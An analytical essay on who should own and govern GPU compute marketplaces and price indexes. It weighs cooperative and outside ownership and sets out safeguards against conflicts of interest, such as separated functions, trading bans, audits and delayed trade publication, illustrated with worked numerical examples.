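A public operator could have a big advantage because a government can require suppliers by law to report their prices. But governments also buy and subsidize compute. Suppose India set its subsidized rates from an index it ran. If all 38,000 GPUs in its scheme were in use and the government paid 40% of the cost, lowering the index by 10 cents per GPU-hour would save the government about $1.1 million a month.

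The legal scholar Henry Hansmann proposed that a firm should be owned by the group that minimizes the combined cost of making decisions together and of everyone else dealing with a firm they don't own. Decisions cost more when the owners want different things. *Governance and Technological Challenge in Digital Solidarity Economies* (2025) applies this test to a South Korean transport platform. It also warns of conflict when a community owns a platform in name while a government or software developer holds the key rights. A cooperative of neoclouds that licensed its matching software from a trading firm could have that problem.

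### When do outside owners serve users better?

*The Governance of Exchanges* (Hart and Moore, 1996) compares a members' cooperative with an exchange owned by an outsider. It concludes that the cooperative does relatively worse as competition increases and as its members' interests become more skewed, which happens when a few members have much more at stake than the rest. Skew matters because a majority vote follows the median member, while what is best for the group depends on the average.

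Suppose a compute marketplace is a cooperative of 96 startups, which each buy 500,000 GPU-hours a year, and four neoclouds, which each sell 12 million. A member proposes requiring suppliers to split every cluster into small lots. This would save each startup $10,000 and cost each neocloud $400,000. The proposal passes 96 to 4, although it would cost the members as a group $640,000.

An outside owner with competitors would probably reject the proposal, because it could charge the startups at most $960,000 more for small lots but would have to pay the neoclouds $1.6 million to stop them from leaving.

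Without competitors, an outside owner has less reason to do what is best for its users. *Cooperatives vs. Outside Ownership* (Hart and Moore, 1998) finds that such an owner typically tailors its decisions to the marginal customer, the one closest to leaving, instead of the average customer. For example, better cluster tests might cost one cent per GPU-hour and be worth three cents to the average user but nothing to users who are about to leave. If raising the fee would drive too many of those users away, the owner will skip the tests. A cooperative whose members all wanted the tests would vote for them.

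Outside ownership is therefore most attractive when users can easily leave and a few have far more at stake than the others. Both conditions seem to hold for compute marketplaces. An index used to settle the main futures contract is different, because hedgers can't switch to another index without leaving the most active market. Pirrong notes that many futures contracts have close to 100% of trading in their product, even though rival exchanges are allowed to copy them.

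Several of the model's other assumptions fit compute poorly. Hart and Moore's cooperative works best when its members want the same things, but neoclouds want high rents and startups want low ones. Members would agree more easily if they were all buyers, but the cooperative would then not be neutral.

The neoclouds might also refuse to join if each member had one vote. If the cooperative counted votes by volume instead, buyers and sellers would each have exactly half, because every GPU-hour sold is also bought. The four neoclouds could then pass any rule they agreed on with the support of one startup, while the startups would need one neocloud and at least 73 of the 96 startups.

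Pirrong's main criticism is that a majority-vote model omits the minority's power to leave. Suppose the startups vote to raise the neoclouds' fee by one cent per GPU-hour and share the proceeds equally among all 100 members. Each startup gains $4,800, and each neocloud loses $115,200 if it can't pass the fee on. In Pirrong's model, members who stand to lose this much can threaten to form their own exchange, so the majority accepts a non-profit that can't pay dividends. The threat would be even stronger in compute, because the neoclouds already sell most of their capacity privately and the startups would be left with a marketplace that had no GPUs. Small buyers would get little protection from large suppliers by threatening to leave themselves.

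The outside owner in these models cares only about the exchange's profit. A trading firm that owns part of an index provider may earn more from its trades than from its shares, so the argument for outside ownership doesn't apply to it. The best owner for a marketplace is probably an investor with no GPUs and no trading business. For a dominant index, there is a better case for a non-profit whose board has equal numbers of buyers and sellers, although such a board could become as deadlocked as PJM's members' committee.

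### Seven safeguards and how they can fail

**Separating functions** keeps confidential information from moving between businesses such as a marketplace and a trading desk. For exchanges that own a broker, the CFTC recommends separate systems, staff and offices, with physical barriers between them. The exchange operator MIAX would also ban shared compliance and risk executives, but would let affiliates share cybersecurity and internal audit to save money. Outsiders can often find out who the directors are and where the offices are, but not who messages whom. Separation also leaves both businesses' profits with the same parent, so the CFTC wants stricter rules for affiliated trading firms.

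**Banning or limiting trading** is meant to reduce the profit an intermediary could make from a conflict of interest. An index provider could forbid its staff, affiliates and large shareholders to trade compute derivatives, and write the ban into its contract with the exchange. The ban could be public, but only exchanges and regulators could check whether traders' positions comply with it. A ban on futures alone is easy to get around, because someone who expects GPU rents to rise can buy CoreWeave shares instead. Limits are harder to enforce than bans. The CFTC considered restricting the net position that an affiliated market maker could hold at the end of a trading period, but decided against it, partly because genuine market makers sometimes hold large positions too.

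**Independent oversight** is meant to stop executives from protecting a profitable affiliate. Outsiders can check the overseers' other jobs, who appointed them and whether they have overruled management. Under the CFTC's proposed test for an exchange's public directors, a formally independent person can still have ties to the business. The test looks back only one year, so someone who left a member trading firm 13 months ago could qualify. A public director may also sit on the board of the exchange's affiliate. Even overseers with no ties can miss a problem if they meet only four times a year and rely on management's reports.

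**Published methods and corrections** make it harder to change an index to suit an owner or client. Anyone can recalculate the index if its inputs are public, and outsiders can still study a dated log of corrections if they aren't. For example, if errors were equally likely in either direction, nine or more of ten corrections would raise the price about 1% of the time. A pattern like that would justify questions, but it could have an innocent cause, such as late data in a rising market. The log omits errors that the provider chose not to correct. A method that allows "expert judgment" also leaves room for favoritism unless the provider records each use of it.

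An outside audit can test what a published log leaves out. Li and colleagues describe Compute Desk's index as compliant with the IOSCO principles and EU benchmark rules, but a neocloud would need to read an auditor's report to learn what anyone had tested. But if an index provider manipulated 10 of 1,000 price decisions and the auditor checked 25 at random, the auditor would miss all 10 more than three-quarters of the time. Checking the days on which futures settle would work better. The provider also normally chooses and pays the auditor, which may be lenient to keep the client.

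Some people would rely on traders instead of auditors. *The Graded Kilobyte* (2026) proposes a market for AI inference (running trained models for customers) in which the same desk publishes an index and lists contracts on it. It argues that speculators would keep the index accurate because correcting a distortion is profitable. This seems too optimistic for cash-settled futures on private GPU deals, which pay according to the index even if it is wrong. A trader who thinks the index is 20 cents too high can sell futures, but will lose money if the index is still too high when they settle.

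**Equal access** prevents an affiliate from getting data sooner or paying lower fees. An outsider can check this by comparing fee schedules and recording when the same price reaches different subscribers. CFTC rules already require exchanges to offer impartial access and comparable fees for comparable services. Under CFTC guidance, exchanges should also limit how their owners use confidential information gained through ownership, and an index provider could voluntarily apply the same limit to its shareholders. But equal terms don't produce equal results, because trading firms will buy a live data feed that costs $10,000 a month and most startups won't.

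**Fees that do not depend on the outcome** remove one reason for an intermediary to prefer high prices or a particular supplier. Customers can check a published fee schedule against their invoices, but hidden rebates and volume discounts can restore the bias. A fee per completed deal still rewards a broker for closing a bad one. A fixed subscription avoids that but costs small users more per GPU-hour. At $24,000 a year, it comes to about half a cent per hour for a company that rents 5 million GPU-hours and 24 cents for one that rents 100,000.

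### Could independence leave a market with too little trading?

The CFTC allows affiliated market makers mainly because a new exchange may have no others. A compute exchange with two products would probably need them mostly at the start.

Instead of using an affiliated market maker, an exchange could pay an unrelated firm. Suppose the firm charges $50,000 a month and the exchange earns $11 on each of 100 trades per business day. The exchange would collect about $23,000 a month in fees and lose about $27,000 a month, or about $323,000 in the first year. CME could easily afford this, but a startup might not be able to. A complete ban on affiliated market makers could therefore help the largest exchanges, even though the rule is meant to make markets fairer. The CFTC also doubts that payments can fully replace an affiliate on an unproven exchange.

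But an affiliate can prolong the shortage of market makers. The CFTC acknowledges that independent firms may refuse to quote prices where they think an affiliate gets better terms. It considered a cap on the affiliate's trading that would tighten as competitors arrived, but preferred its simpler fill-last rule, which achieves little if competitors never come. A compute exchange could instead set a date for the affiliate to leave, such as two years after launch, which would give the exchange a reason to recruit other firms early. If it failed to recruit them, hedgers might find nobody to trade with, so the exchange should probably first stop the affiliate from opening new positions and only later stop it from quoting.

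### Does publishing trades scare suppliers away?

Publishing every trade would make an index much easier to check, but suppliers may stop contributing if competitors can work out their prices. Even an average can reveal them. Suppose only two neoclouds rent out a narrow grade of compute, 10,000 GPU-hours each, and the index provider publishes an average of $2.50. The neocloud that charged $2.40 can work out that its competitor charged $2.60. Suppliers' customers may also have insisted on secrecy, and a large AI lab whose price was revealed could sign its next contract with another supplier.

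A provider can publish the number of trades, their total volume and the largest contributor's share each day, then release individual trades without names several months later. An auditor could see everything immediately. Futures would already have settled on any false price by the time the trades were released, so the delay weakens the public check, but outsiders could still discover that a provider was unreliable. Nobody seems to have measured how many compute suppliers would withdraw under rules like these.

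Independence may also encourage companies to share information. The CFTC observes that traders may withhold confidential information from an exchange if they think it could reach a competitor. A neocloud might likewise share its contracts with an index company that has no trading affiliate, but refuse to share them with one partly owned by a trading firm.

### One large venue or several small ones

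If users distrust a marketplace with conflicts of interest, competitors may open. This gives users a choice, but it also divides trading among more marketplaces, which can make a price index easier to manipulate. In the earlier manipulation example, a trader needed more than 685 futures contracts to profit from overpaying for GPUs. If the same trading were split evenly across three marketplaces and the index used only one of them, 229 contracts would be enough.

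An index that combined data from all three would avoid this problem. Futures are harder to combine, because each exchange usually sends its trades to its own clearing house. Suppose a neocloud sells 100 contracts on one exchange and buys 100 similar ones on another. Its gains and losses nearly cancel out, but it still has to deposit the earlier margin of $29,200 on each side, or $58,400 in total.

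Traders save money by using the same exchange, which eventually gives that exchange the power to raise fees or ignore complaints. Pirrong argues that an exchange can admit just enough members to keep a competitor from opening, but fewer than would be best for customers. Cespa and Vives, in *Exchange Competition, Entry, and Welfare*, find in a theoretical model that free entry produces better liquidity and welfare than an unregulated monopoly, but can also lead to too many exchanges. That supports letting new compute exchanges open, though it doesn't show how many the market can sustain. The CFTC's doubts about whether compute trading is liquid enough suggest that the number may be small.

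### A trading group and an index company compared

A hypothetical trading group runs a marketplace, an index and a trading desk. The marketplace handles 10 million GPU-hours a month at an average price of $2.40 per GPU-hour and charges 2% of the price. The group calculates its index from those trades, and its desk has bought 1,000 futures that settle on the index.

A separate, hypothetical company runs only an index, which it calculates from contracts that 20 neoclouds report each week. Its founders and a pension fund own it. It earns $2 million a year, including a flat license fee of $1.2 million from one derivatives exchange.

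| Test of neutrality | Trading group | Index company |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | One parent profits from all three businesses | No trading firm has a stake, but the pension fund may own shares in neoclouds |
| Trading positions | The desk gains $7,300 for each cent the index rises | None of its own, though staff or owners may have some |
| Fees | A 10-cent rise in prices adds $20,000 a month | No link to the price, but 60% of income comes from one exchange |
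| Confidential information | Buyers' orders, suppliers' free capacity and unpublished index values | Neoclouds' contracts and unpublished index values |

The trading group fails all four tests. If the index and the marketplace's prices rose by 10 cents, it would gain $93,000 in the first month. It could distort the index without overpaying for any GPUs, by changing the filter that decides which trades count. Separate staff, an outside audit and a ban on speculative trading would reduce the danger, but the parent would still profit from both the desk and the index.

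The index company does much better, though it passes none of the tests completely. If its data became unreliable, it might hesitate to suspend the index for fear of losing the exchange that provides most of its income. All its contributors are sellers, and the largest few could threaten to stop reporting if a new method lowered the published price. An employee who learned early that the settlement price would be five cents higher than traders expected could make $7,300 by buying 200 futures. The founders could also sell the company to a trading firm. The exchange could reserve the right to end its license if that happened, but it would then need another index for existing futures.

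The trading group may also have the more accurate index, because it sees trades as they happen. Suppose rents rise by 30 cents in the week before a settlement, and the index company's data are a week old. An AI company that had bought 100 futures would receive $21,900 less from its hedge than it should. If the trading group instead raised its index by three cents to help its own traders, a neocloud that had sold 100 futures would lose only $2,190.

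The delay hurts buyers when rents rise and sellers when they fall, so its effects may roughly balance out for a company that hedges for years. Deliberate distortion wouldn't balance out, because the group would always choose the direction that suited its trading desk. The index company could reduce its delay by licensing daily trade data from several marketplaces. But if it could get that data only from the trading group, it would depend on a supplier that profits from the index it publishes.
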